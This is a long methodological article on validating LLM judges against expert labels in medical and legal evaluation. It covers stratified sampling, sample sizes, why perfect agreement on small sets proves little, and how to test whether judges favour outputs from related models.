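Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. One way to form the strata is by the judge's own verdict, because the outputs it marks as failing contain most of the errors. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 discharge summaries, of which 600 contain a serious error. The judge fails 480 of those 600 and 520 of the rest, so its true sensitivity is 80 percent.

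| | Summaries the judge fails | Summaries the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Summaries that experts label | 250 | 225 |
| Errors that experts find | 120 | 3 |
| Weight of each labelled summary | 4 | 40 |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 480 | 120 |

Without the weights, the judge seems to have caught 120 of 123 errors, or 98 percent. The weighted estimate is 480 of 600, or 80 percent, which is correct. But this estimate depends heavily on the three errors that experts found among the passed summaries. If they had found two, the estimate would have been 86 percent, and if they had found four, 75 percent.

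This sample measures sensitivity to within about 18 percentage points. A plain random sample of 475 summaries would narrow that to about 15, and the best split of the labels, about 50 summaries the judge flagged and 425 it passed, would narrow it only to 14. Labelling more flagged summaries shows how often the judge's flags are correct, but it does little to measure sensitivity, because the errors the judge missed are all among the summaries it passed.

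Enriching the sample with faulty outputs works better if the evaluator finds them without relying on the judge, for example by using complaints, a weaker model's outputs or planted errors. If the judge catches 90 of 100 planted errors, its estimated sensitivity is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±6 points. That estimate applies only to the kinds of errors planted, and real errors may be harder to spot.

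### Sampling methods that save labels

Stratified sampling can also reduce the number of labels needed, even if the sample isn't enriched. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested this on search results that an LLM had graded for relevance. They sorted the grades into strata and picked a stratum at random, with larger strata more likely to be picked. They compared one LLM grade from that stratum with a human grade, and repeated both the pick and the comparison until the interval around their estimate was no wider than ±0.05. Each stratum's share of the sample is therefore roughly the same as its share of all the grades. The method saves labels if errors are concentrated in some strata, because the estimate then varies less from sample to sample.

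The reported saving of up to 85 percent comes from Qwen3 30B on one of three test collections, where the number of labels fell from about 824 to 115. The strata there combined the grade with the probability the model had assigned to it. On the other two collections, with strata based on the grade alone, the savings were between 12 and 51 percent.

Those savings are for the mean absolute error, the average distance between the LLM's grade and the human one. For Cohen's kappa, the best saving was about 20 percent. On the collection with the 85 percent result, stratified sampling needed more labels than random sampling to estimate kappa for all three models. For one model, the number rose from 1,298 to 3,025 with two strata. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to one stratum holding over 85 percent of the grades, because their kappa formula requires a fair number of items from every stratum.

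The stratified kappa estimates on that collection were also poor. They averaged 0.13 and 0.15 over ten runs, while Qwen's true kappa was 0.21, so the error exceeded the 0.05 the procedure was supposed to allow. The study supports random sampling for evaluators who report kappa when most outputs are sound, as is usual in medicine and law.

*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, uses a Chernoff bound to derive a minimum number of labels for estimating the intraclass correlation. The evaluator chooses a margin of error, ε, and the largest acceptable probability, δ, that the sample estimate misses the true value by more than ε, then solves the bound for the number of items. The derivation assumes normally distributed scores, a true correlation not close to 1, and a sample large enough for the estimate to be roughly normal. The last assumption is a weakness because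 people who ask for the minimum number of labels usually can't collect a large sample.

The same work from 2025 compares seven ways of choosing the items:

- random selection
- stratified selection
- query by committee, which favours items on which several models disagree
- a stratified version of query by committee
- clustering, which groups similar texts and samples across the groups
- maximum variation
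- density-based selection

Clustering did best among the selection methods tested on four sets of human ratings, two of them medical. The abstract reports up to 41 percent better precision than random selection, while the poster by Unell and colleagues reports up to 31 percent when only a small number of items are labeled. Both figures are best cases, so neither is a safe basis for planning a smaller sample.

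A follow-up paper, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), uses other LLMs to choose which items experts label. The method draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge agrees with the other LLMs on each. Experts then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Across 75 combinations of judge and rating task, with 5 to 50 items labeled, the average error fell by 18.7 percent, and reaching the same error took 32.5 percent fewer labels. In the best medical example, experts needed to label 25 items instead of 50, which saved $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

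The gain is an average over many trials. The method beat random selection in only 54 percent of individual trials, and at 50 labels the two were about even. It is also designed to improve the estimate, not to produce a valid confidence interval, which an evaluator needs to show that a judge meets a required standard. It may be useful for a quick early check when experts can label only 10 or 20 items.

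### Criteria from one answer are not independent

All the calculations so far assume independent items. But a judge that misreads an answer will probably get several of its criteria wrong, so ten criteria from one answer provide less information than ten criteria from ten answers. The design effect measures this loss. With *m* criteria per answer and a correlation of *r* between the judge's errors on the same answer,

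design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

The effective sample size is the number of criteria divided by the design effect, an idea that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). Suppose experts label 341 criteria from 45 answers, or about 7.6 per answer, and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + (7.6 − 1) × 0.2, or about 2.3, so the 341 criteria are worth about 147 independent ones.

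| Correlation within an answer | Effective number of criteria | 95% interval at a kappa of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 341 | ±0.08 |
| 0.05 | 257 | ±0.10 |
| 0.2 | 147 | ±0.13 |
| 0.5 | 80 | ±0.18 |
| 1 | 45 | ±0.23 |

Longer rubrics can't make up for having few answers. At a correlation of 0.2, the 45 answers could not be equivalent to more than 45/0.2 = 225 independent criteria, however many criteria the experts labelled. Rubrics of unequal length lower the effective number of criteria further. Drozdov and colleagues use rubrics with between 1 and 31 criteria for legal research. If the standard deviation of rubric length were half the average length in the example above, the 341 criteria would be equivalent to only about 127 independent ones.

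A bootstrap that resamples whole answers, keeping each answer's criteria together, gives a correct interval without the evaluator having to know the correlation, provided there are enough answers. Software such as glide-py's *Clustered data* takes a similar approach to conversations in which a judge labels each turn, treating the turns of one conversation as a cluster. Answers can also form clusters, for example when several systems answer the same question, and the evaluator should then resample whole questions.

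### More items or more experts per item

An evaluator who can collect 300 expert ratings can have one expert label 300 items or three experts label the same 100. Suppose the judge and each expert are right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no criteria, and their errors are independent.

| | 300 items, one expert each | 100 items, three experts each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected agreement with the reference | 82% | 88% |
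| 95% interval | 78% to 86% | 81% to 94% |
| Judge's true accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The estimate from three experts has a wider interval than the one from single ratings, but it is much closer to the true value. The interval from single ratings excludes the true value because the experts' own mistakes count against the judge. Labelling more items would only narrow that interval around 82 percent.

When comparing two systems or two judges, it can be better to have experts rate each item only once, since their mistakes lower both scores. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each document consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

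The number of items needed also depends on the statistic. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), adding items helped more than adding ratings per item when the evaluator counted how often one model beat another. Adding ratings per item helped more when the evaluator measured the average distance from the human ratings. In that case, even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters to tell the models apart, which few hospitals or law firms could afford.

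Raters also have habits, such as strictness, that affect every item they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raises the total number of ratings needed. On a set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches. A similar problem arises when one strict physician labels 500 summaries, because the confidence interval for those 500 items doesn't account for the chance that another physician would have been more lenient.

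Adding experts brings diminishing returns when the aim is to measure the expert baseline. In an example by Vanbelle and colleagues, three obstetricians would each have to classify 144 recordings to measure their agreement to within 5 points, while eight would each have to classify 95. Using eight instead of three reduces the number of recordings by a third but raises the total number of ratings from 432 to 760.

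For most validations, a sensible compromise is to have three experts rate 50 to 100 items and one expert rate the rest. The shared items show how often the experts disagree and whether any of them is unusually strict, and the remaining items make the estimate of the judge's agreement with experts more precise. The evaluator should choose the shared items at random, because experts disagree more on difficult items and a set with too many or too few of them would misstate how often experts disagree overall.

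### Sample sizes by use

The table below assumes that the items are independent and were not used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. The rows on kappa also assume evenly split labels. If experts label several criteria per answer, the required number of labels is the table's figure multiplied by the design effect. The ranking row uses the factor from the first section by which a judge shrinks the gap between two systems. This factor is the judge's accuracy on sound outputs plus its accuracy on faulty ones, minus 1, and the row assumes both accuracies are 90 percent. The figure for estimating a pass rate includes only the labels needed to measure the judge's errors, and correcting the rate adds further uncertainty.

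| Use of the score | What the sample can show | Items to label |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an unusable judge | A kappa of 0.6, to within 0.22 | 50 |
| Showing that a judge clears a fixed bar | A true kappa of 0.70 is above 0.60 (80% chance of success) | 503 |
| Ranking two systems | The difference between the judge's factors for the two systems, to within 0.12 | 200 per system, half of them faulty |
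| Estimating a pass rate | Accuracy of 90% on faulty and on sound outputs, each to within 5 points | 140 faulty and 140 sound |
| Screening outputs, with experts checking some of those that pass | A sensitivity of 90%, to within 10 points | 35 faulty, or about 580 at random if 6% are faulty |
| Clearing outputs with no further check | A true sensitivity of 95% is above 90% (80% chance of success) | 240 faulty, or about 4,000 at random if 6% are faulty |

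## Why perfect agreement on a small set proves little

A judge that disagrees with experts on one output in twelve would still agree with them on all 30 items in a sample about 7 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees a perfect score on 30 items, concludes that the judge is as good as an expert and stops labelling could therefore be wrong. The way the evaluator chose the items or counted agreement can also raise the chance of a perfect score well above 7 percent.

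### The zero-disagreement bound

Suppose a judge disagrees with the experts on a share *d* of all outputs. If the evaluator draws *n* independent outputs at random, the chance of seeing no disagreements is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *d* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 items, *d* is 0.095. If the true disagreement rate were above 9.5 percent, more than 95 percent of 30-item samples would contain at least one disagreement. Perfect agreement on 30 items therefore rules out rates above 9.5 percent at one-sided 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates.

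The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *d*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *d* is small, ln(1 − *d*) is close to −*d*, so *d* is about 3/*n*.

| Items, all in agreement | Highest disagreement rate not ruled out | Rule of three | Kappa at that rate, if labels are evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 0.48 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.81 |
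| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.94 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.98 |

The bound also applies to each label separately, where it is often much weaker. Suppose a judge and an expert agree on 100 discharge summaries, five of which contain a serious error. Their overall disagreement rate is probably below 3 percent. But the judge has been tested on only five summaries with serious errors, so it could still miss up to 45 percent of such summaries in future.

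### Intervals that collapse

The usual calculations for kappa don't show this uncertainty. The simple formula for its standard error contains the factor √(*a*(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the observed agreement. When *a* is 1, the standard error is zero, so the 95 percent interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00.

A bootstrap can't show how uncertain a perfect kappa is. If the judge and the expert agree on every labelled item, they also agree on every item in every resample, so every resample gives a kappa of 1.

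In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of how clinical chatbots handle interruptions, an LLM judge matched the annotators on 59 of 60 trials. Its kappa was 0.942, with an interval from 0.795 to 1.000. If the judge had matched them on all 60, a bootstrap or the simple formula would have given an interval of zero width, even though 60 perfect trials can't rule out a disagreement rate of 4.9 percent.

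The two annotators agreed on all 60 trials, for a kappa of 1.000. If the labels were yes or no, the judge's kappa implies that only 10 or 11 trials had the rarer label. Perfect agreement on so few trials doesn't rule out the annotators disagreeing on about a quarter of trials with that label.

Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same label, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Software may return an error or a blank. An evaluator who reports "100 percent agreement" instead leaves out the important fact that the sample contained only one kind of label.

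### Easy or one-sided items

Perfect scores are unusual. Li and colleagues compared 13 healthcare studies that reported how often a judge agreed with experts, and found rates from 66 to 96 percent. If a single expert is right 90 percent of the time, even a flawless judge has only a 4 percent chance of matching that expert on 30 out of 30 items. When a judge does get a perfect score, it therefore makes sense to look for a cause, starting with the items.

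Even a weak judge can agree perfectly with an expert if the question is easy enough. *KoAGE* (2026) tests whether LLMs know new Korean words and can coin their own. In all 60 sessions, the judge and a Korean-language expert agreed on whether a group of LLM agents had settled on a name (a kappa of 1.00). They agreed on how many agents shared the name in 93 percent of the sessions. On 150 other judgments with three possible grades, agreement was 81 percent.

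Perfect agreement among experts may mean that the items are easy, or just that the sample is small. In *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, three radiologists each rated the same 20 responses and agreed on all of them. The paper cites this as support for its judge, which had correctly classified 123 of 140 responses. But a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a 14 percent disagreement rate among the radiologists, which would be higher than the judge's own error rate of 12 percent. A better way to test whether the items are easy is to run a small, cheap model as a second judge. If it also scores perfectly, the sample can't be used to distinguish a good judge from a poor one.

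High agreement can mean little when most items in a set have the same label, which a count of the labels will show. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had LLMs look for faulty items in a grammar test. A panel of three LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94.9 percent of the items but found only 11 percent of the faulty ones. Only 5.5 percent of the items were faulty, so a panel that flagged nothing would have agreed about as often.

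A judge can also have a near-perfect kappa on one outcome and still make errors on another. The judge panel in *SycoEval-EM* matched physicians on whether a model gave in to a patient's pressure, but it missed every evasive reply. It classed 55.8 percent of the conversations as appropriate refusals, while the two physicians classed 49.5 and 44.2 percent that way. The panel had probably counted some of the evasive replies as refusals, which made the models look safer.

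### Labels reused from writing the prompt

Suppose a judge agrees with an expert on 25 of 30 items. The developer reads the five disagreements, adds a rule to the prompt for each one, and runs the judge again on the same items. It now agrees with the expert on all 30. If each rule helps only with the item it was written for, the judge's agreement on new outputs is still about 83 percent.

Arawjo counts even informal changes like these as cheating, comparable to searching the data for a significant result. He also notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the labels used to adjust the judge from those used to validate it. Warning signs include a prompt with oddly specific rules and a score that climbed over several rounds on the same items. The clearest evidence is a lower score on items the developer has never seen.

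### The best of many prompts

An evaluator can get a perfect score without reading a single disagreement, simply by trying enough prompts. Suppose 20 prompt variants each truly agree with experts 80 percent of the time. One variant has a 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7 percent chance of a perfect score on 10 items. If the variants' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is perfect is

1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

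With 30 items, that chance falls to about 2 percent. But there is still a 60 percent chance that the best variant matches the experts on at least 28 of the 30 (93 percent).

Real variants usually run on the same model and differ by a few sentences, so they tend to fail on the same items and are not independent. If the sample includes an item that the model always gets wrong, no variant can get a perfect score. Twenty variants that behaved like five independent ones would have a 43 percent chance of producing at least one perfect score on 10 items. If all 20 always gave the same verdicts, the chance would be only 10.7 percent.

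The same effect appears in Arawjo's support-ticket test, although its prompts were for sorting tickets rather than judging answers. Someone who picked whichever of the eight prompts scored highest on 20 tickets would have chosen an inferior one 43 percent of the time.

Choosing among judge models has the same effect, though a smaller one when there are few candidates. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice tasks, compared three LLMs with legal experts on a pilot sample and kept the one whose scores correlated best with the experts'. That was a sensible way to choose, but the winner's correlation on the pilot is probably a little too high. Readers can't judge the size of this effect unless a study reports how many prompts and models it tried. A large gap between the winning prompt and near-identical ones suggests that luck played a part.

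### Experts who saw the judge's verdict

People tend to shift towards a verdict they have seen, so a perfect score is more likely when experts see the judge's verdicts before labeling. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10 percent of outputs. If the experts label 30 outputs without seeing its verdicts and make no mistakes, the chance of a perfect score is 4 percent. If they see the verdicts and accept half of the errors, the chance rises to 21 percent.

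To check whether seeing the judge's verdicts influenced the experts, evaluators can have other experts label some of the same items without the verdicts. If this second group agrees with the judge much less often, that suggests the verdicts influenced the first group. It is also suspicious if experts agree with the judge much more than they agree with each other.

Blinding the human raters takes little effort. *Tiny Moves* (2026) gave its raters the same prompt as the judge but didn't show them the judge's verdicts or one another's labels.

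### Generous definitions of agreement

Some studies count near misses as agreement. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how LLMs respond to people in a mental-health crisis, had raters score replies from 1 to 5 and reported how often two scores were within one point of each other. The two human raters were that close on 95.3 percent of replies. But a judge that always gave a 3 would be within one point of every score except 1 and 5. The study also reports the average distance between scores, which doesn't have this weakness.

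How a study counts ambiguous cases can also inflate agreement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a study of AI agents, counted ambiguous cases as agreeing with the judge and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are ambiguous and the judge matches the experts on 85 of the other 90. Agreement is 95 percent if the ambiguous answers count as matches, 94 percent if the evaluator drops them, and 85 percent if they count as misses.

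A lenient rule doesn't guarantee a high kappa. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of LLMs as counsellors, excluded replies that an expert rated as neutral, leaving 86 to 91 per comparison. Its two experts didn't see the judge's predictions. Agreement was 78 to 87 percent, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Readers should be wary if a study reports agreement without the number of exact matches or the number of items it excluded.

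### A diagnostic agent with 100 matches out of 100

In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM called DiagAgent to order medical examinations and then make a diagnosis. GPT-4o judged whether each diagnosis matched the one on record. To check GPT-4o's judgments, three senior physicians independently labeled 100 randomly chosen instances. GPT-4o matched the majority label on all 100.

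This result is stronger than most perfect scores. The sample was random, so the 3 percent bound applies if the instances were independent. The items also weren't all easy. The three physicians agreed with GPT-4o on 82, 100 and 96 instances. Since GPT-4o always matched the majority, they must have dissented from the majority on 18, 0 and 4 instances. At most one of three people can be in the minority on a yes-or-no question, so the physicians split on 22 different instances.

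DiagAgent's diagnostic accuracy in full simulated consultations was 11 points higher than the next best model's. If GPT-4o misjudges no more than 3 percent of each system's diagnoses, its errors can't explain that lead. But the sample doesn't show that the 3 percent limit holds for each system separately.

The main gap is that Qiu and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 sampled diagnoses were right and how many were wrong. The largest version of DiagAgent got about 12 percent of diagnoses wrong when it received the real examination results, and 37 percent wrong when it had to choose the examinations itself. If 12 of the sampled diagnoses were wrong, GPT-4o could still be accepting up to 22 percent of wrong diagnoses. If 37 were wrong, the limit would be 8 percent. Qiu and colleagues also do not say whether the physicians could see GPT-4o's verdicts.

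The check also covered whether a recommended examination appeared in the reference list. The paper reports 96.67 percent agreement for GPT-4o on this question, which must be a mistake because agreement on 100 yes-or-no labels has to be a whole percentage. The figure may have been copied from the physicians' average agreement with the majority, which is also 96.67 percent. The mistake doesn't undermine the result for diagnoses, but raw counts would have made it easier to resolve.

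GPT-4o's task was also narrow, because it was given the correct diagnosis for comparison. The check supports using GPT-4o to make that comparison, but not to judge a diagnosis when the correct one is unknown.

### MedCaseAgent's 30 ratings of ten cases

*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on patients with rare diseases. The paper compares the system's LLM judges with five clinicians on ten hospital cases. Each clinician reviewed six cases and each case had three reviews, which gave 30 pairs of ratings.

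The judges and clinicians scored factuality, coherence, omissions and citation accuracy out of 10 each, and scores within two points of each other counted as agreement. The judges agreed with the clinicians on 23 to 26 of the 30 ratings. This rule is generous, because a judge that always gave a 6 would agree with every clinician's score from 4 to 8.

Chu and colleagues also report quadratically weighted kappas of 0.69 to 0.76, which are better evidence because a judge that always gave the same score would have a kappa of 0. The judges' scores clearly rose and fell with the clinicians'. Omissions had the most agreements within two points (26 of 30) but the lowest weighted kappa (0.69), so the two measures rank the four qualities differently.

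For hallucinations (invented content), the judges and the clinicians agreed on all 30 ratings, and every rating was a pass. The paper correctly lists kappa as undefined and notes that its estimates don't account for repeated ratings of the same case. But it still presents the 30 matches as part of the evidence that the judges agree with clinicians.

These 30 ratings can't show whether the judges can detect a hallucination, because a judge that passed everything would have scored the same. The ratings are better evidence about MedCaseAgent, since three clinicians reviewed each case and found nothing invented. But with only ten cases, up to 26 percent of the system's reports could still contain a hallucination that clinicians would notice.

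### What to do about a perfect score

The evaluator should first report an exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial probabilities instead of an estimated standard error, for each label and for all items together. If several ratings concern the same answer, it is more cautious to count answers than ratings. For yes-or-no rates on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which is easy to compute and doesn't shrink to zero width when every item matches. For 30 matches out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 88.6 to 100 percent.

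The second step is to add hard cases and cases with the label missing from the set. If a judge catches all of 29 faulty outputs, we can say with one-sided 95 percent confidence that it catches more than 90 percent of faults of that kind. To say with the same confidence that it catches more than 95 percent, it would have to catch all of 59.

Finding enough faults can be difficult. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), clinicians had labelled so few answers as unsafe that the researchers couldn't measure the judge's sensitivity. They built another blinded set of 72 answers, favouring cases with missing information and prompts that forced the model to commit to an answer. They didn't use the judge's labels to select answers, because that would have biased the estimate. This set contained only eight unsafe answers. The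 judge caught seven, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 47 to almost 100 percent.

If the evaluator has already used the labels to write or choose a prompt, only a fresh held-out set can test how well the judge agrees with experts. The evaluator fixes the model and prompt, has experts label new items blind, and runs the judge once. A judge that agrees with experts 80 percent of the time in the long run has an 11 percent chance of a perfect score on 10 new items and a 0.1 percent chance on 30. An evaluator who then changes the prompt because of the result needs another new set.

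An evaluator can use a small set of human labels to estimate a judge's errors and correct its scores. If the judge agrees with every label, the estimated error is zero. Arawjo therefore also suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set for each system or condition. For yes-or-no labels, one is a false positive and the other a false negative. For graded scores, the judge's score is one step too high on one item and one step too low on the other. This adds some disagreement without making the judge look too strict or too lenient.

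With 30 perfect matches on evenly split labels, the two added disagreements lower agreement to 30 out of 32 and kappa to 0.875. The simple formula then gives an interval for kappa from 0.71 to the maximum of 1. With 300 matches, agreement would still be 99.3 percent. For MedCaseAgent's hallucination ratings, the adjustment changes kappa from undefined to −0.03, which reflects how little can be learned about the judges from those ratings.

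Arawjo offers the adjustment, which adds two invented errors to the data, as a stopgap until his software handles perfect agreement properly, and he asks researchers to disclose the invented items. The adjustment makes the analysis more cautious about chance, but it doesn't correct for testing the judge on labels that the developer has already used to write the prompt.

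## Testing whether a judge favours related models

A hospital might use a GPT model to compare discharge summaries from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. If the judge scores the GPT summaries too high, the hospital may buy the wrong system. A single kappa for all the summaries would barely reveal this bias, because it pools the three model families. Labelling more summaries would make that kappa more precise but no better at revealing the bias.

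### Own outputs, family and machine-written text

Self-preference means that a judge scores text from its own model too highly. Family preference extends this bias to other models in the same family. A judge may also prefer machine-written text to human-written text, whichever company's model wrote it. Switching to an unrelated judge can help with self-preference and family preference, but not with a preference that all LLMs share.

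Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the HealthBench questions and grade their own and each other's answers. They had no physicians' verdicts on these answers, so they used the majority vote of five LLMs from different families as the reference. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 showed self-preference but not family preference, scoring its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100 and those of gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, 1.5 points too low.

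In the same data, all three Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model, by 3 to 11 points. The paper presents this as a family effect, but it probably isn't one. Qwen 3 30B, an unrelated judge, overrated the same model by 4.9 points, more than either of the larger Gemma judges did. Many judges seem to score that model's answers inaccurately.

### Why a judge might favour related models

One explanation for self-preference is that judges favour a familiar style. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite both candidates' answers in the same style. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had given its own answers a win rate 18.7 points higher than the reference judges did, and the rewriting reduced this gap to 7.2 points. Hiding the models' names is not much of a safeguard, because a judge can favour its own answers without being told who wrote them. In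 *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that naming the model behind each medical answer slightly reduced self-preference.

Another explanation is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. The judges gave the words in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of belonging to the same family by 61 percent. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since good writing may also be easier to predict. Pombal and colleagues found that the preference was less strongly linked to perplexity than to answer length or a judge's ability to recognise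 its own text.

Related models may also share gaps in knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that a GPT judge may give high scores to clinical text containing errors that GPT models consistently miss. The best evidence for this comes from programming, where running the code shows whether it works. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether programs would pass certain tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own failing programs as failing programs written by unrelated models. This was partly because its failures were harder to spot. When programs were compared within four groups of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups, but it was zero in the easiest.

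In medicine and law, the most worrying explanation for a judge favouring related models is that they share the same gaps in knowledge. Rewriting an answer may remove a familiar style, but it won't help a judge detect a wrong dose that every model in its family would mark as correct.

### Better outputs or a biased judge

A judge may rate its own family highest because that family's outputs are the best. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of the competing ones. The eight judges as a group also put Claude Opus 5 clearly first, so its high ranking of itself does not by itself show bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8 percent of the others, but it still placed them higher than the other judges did.

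Simply comparing the scores a judge gives its own outputs with those it gives other models' outputs is an unreliable test of self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) made this comparison for ten judges. The differences ranged from 1.09 points in favour of a judge's own outputs (Kimi K2.6) to 0.90 points against them (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison.

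### The crossed design

To separate quality from bias, every judge grades outputs from every family, and experts grade the same outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose one judge's average scores look like this:

| | Judge's own family | Another family |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 78 | 62 |
| Experts' average score | 70 | 60 |
| Judge minus experts | 8 | 2 |

The judge's scores put its own family 16 points ahead. The experts also prefer that family, but only by 10 points. The family preference is the remaining 6 points:

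(78 − 70) − (62 − 60) = 8 − 2 = 6.

Subtracting the experts' scores removes real differences in quality. Subtracting the 2 points for the other family removes the judge's general leniency.

The other judges help explain the 6 points. Suppose an unrelated judge scores the first family 7 points higher than the experts do, and the second family 2 points higher. Then 5 of the 6 points probably come from a trait of the first family's answers that LLM judges generally score highly, such as length, and switching judges would remove only about 1 point.

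A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can also seem to favour one model family. If it gives every answer 66 points, its scores will exceed the experts' by 8 points for a family they rate at 58 and by 2 points for a family they rate at 64. The difference is again 6 points, although the judge treats both families alike. The evaluator can avoid this error by comparing outputs that the experts rated about equally, or by using a regression that accounts for how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality.

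The estimate needs a fairly large sample because it combines the uncertainty from two families. Suppose the gap between the judge's score and the experts' varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 answers per family, the 95 percent interval around the 6-point estimate runs from about 0.5 to 11.5, and with 400 it runs from about 3 to 9.

### Estimates of family preference

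Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts. The same nine models then graded all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained annotators also graded every answer, and their average score served as the reference. The regression was, in simplified form,

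judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative).

Here γ is the self-preference and λ is the family preference. β can differ between judges, so a judge that gave every answer 66 points would correctly show no preference.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and that both the GPT and the Claude judges overrated other models from their own families. They counted an effect as significant if its 90 percent interval excluded zero, which is looser than the usual 95 percent. The self-preference was small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, but they point out that a gap of that size can decide which of two strong models ranks higher. For most judges, self-preference was greater on open questions than on summaries.

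The human scores used as the reference were rather noisy. The annotators' alpha was only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81 percent of the time. Because of this noise, the regression doesn't fully correct for answer quality, so a strong model that correctly gives its own good answers high scores may look biased. The results were similar when LLMs from other families provided the reference scores, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out preferences that all the LLMs share.

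Awuni and colleagues used a fully crossed design with four older families of open models. Four judges compared answers to 194 general prompts for each of the six pairs of families, in both orders of presentation, which made 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the results concern only family preference. The table shows how often each family won, with a tie counting as half a win. Some differences are slightly off because of rounding.

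| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other judges | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| All four | 55.1% | 48.3% | 6.7 (5.3 to 8.4) |

The Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, but this is visible only when judges are compared with each other. Looking only at each judge's own scores, the Qwen judge gave Qwen 16 points more than it gave the other families on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi 0.4 points less. These gaps make Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

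Two language-technology researchers agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 comparisons, but experts did not grade all of these answers. Taking the researchers' verdicts into account left the family effect almost unchanged, though this is a weak check on answer quality because their kappa was only 0.48. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The judges reversed their choice on 55 percent of pairs when the answers swapped places, and counting these reversals as ties may have hidden some of the preference. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the overall estimate to 3.7 points.

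The medical evidence comes from newer models. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95 percent interval 1.18 to 1.26). The preference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 200 simulated consultations, the average preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on the length of the conversation.

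Judges also placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did. According to the paper, this figure can't separate family preference from self-preference, because it includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Combining the two averages gives a rough split, if both weight all the models equally. Compared with unrelated judges, a model would have ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher, so most of the preference would extend to the family.

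The study has no physicians' grades yet. It shows that the judges' scores differ by model family, but not which judges agree more closely with medical experts. If physicians also preferred the GPT answers, the GPT judges could be right and the others too harsh.

### Studies that found no preference or a negative one

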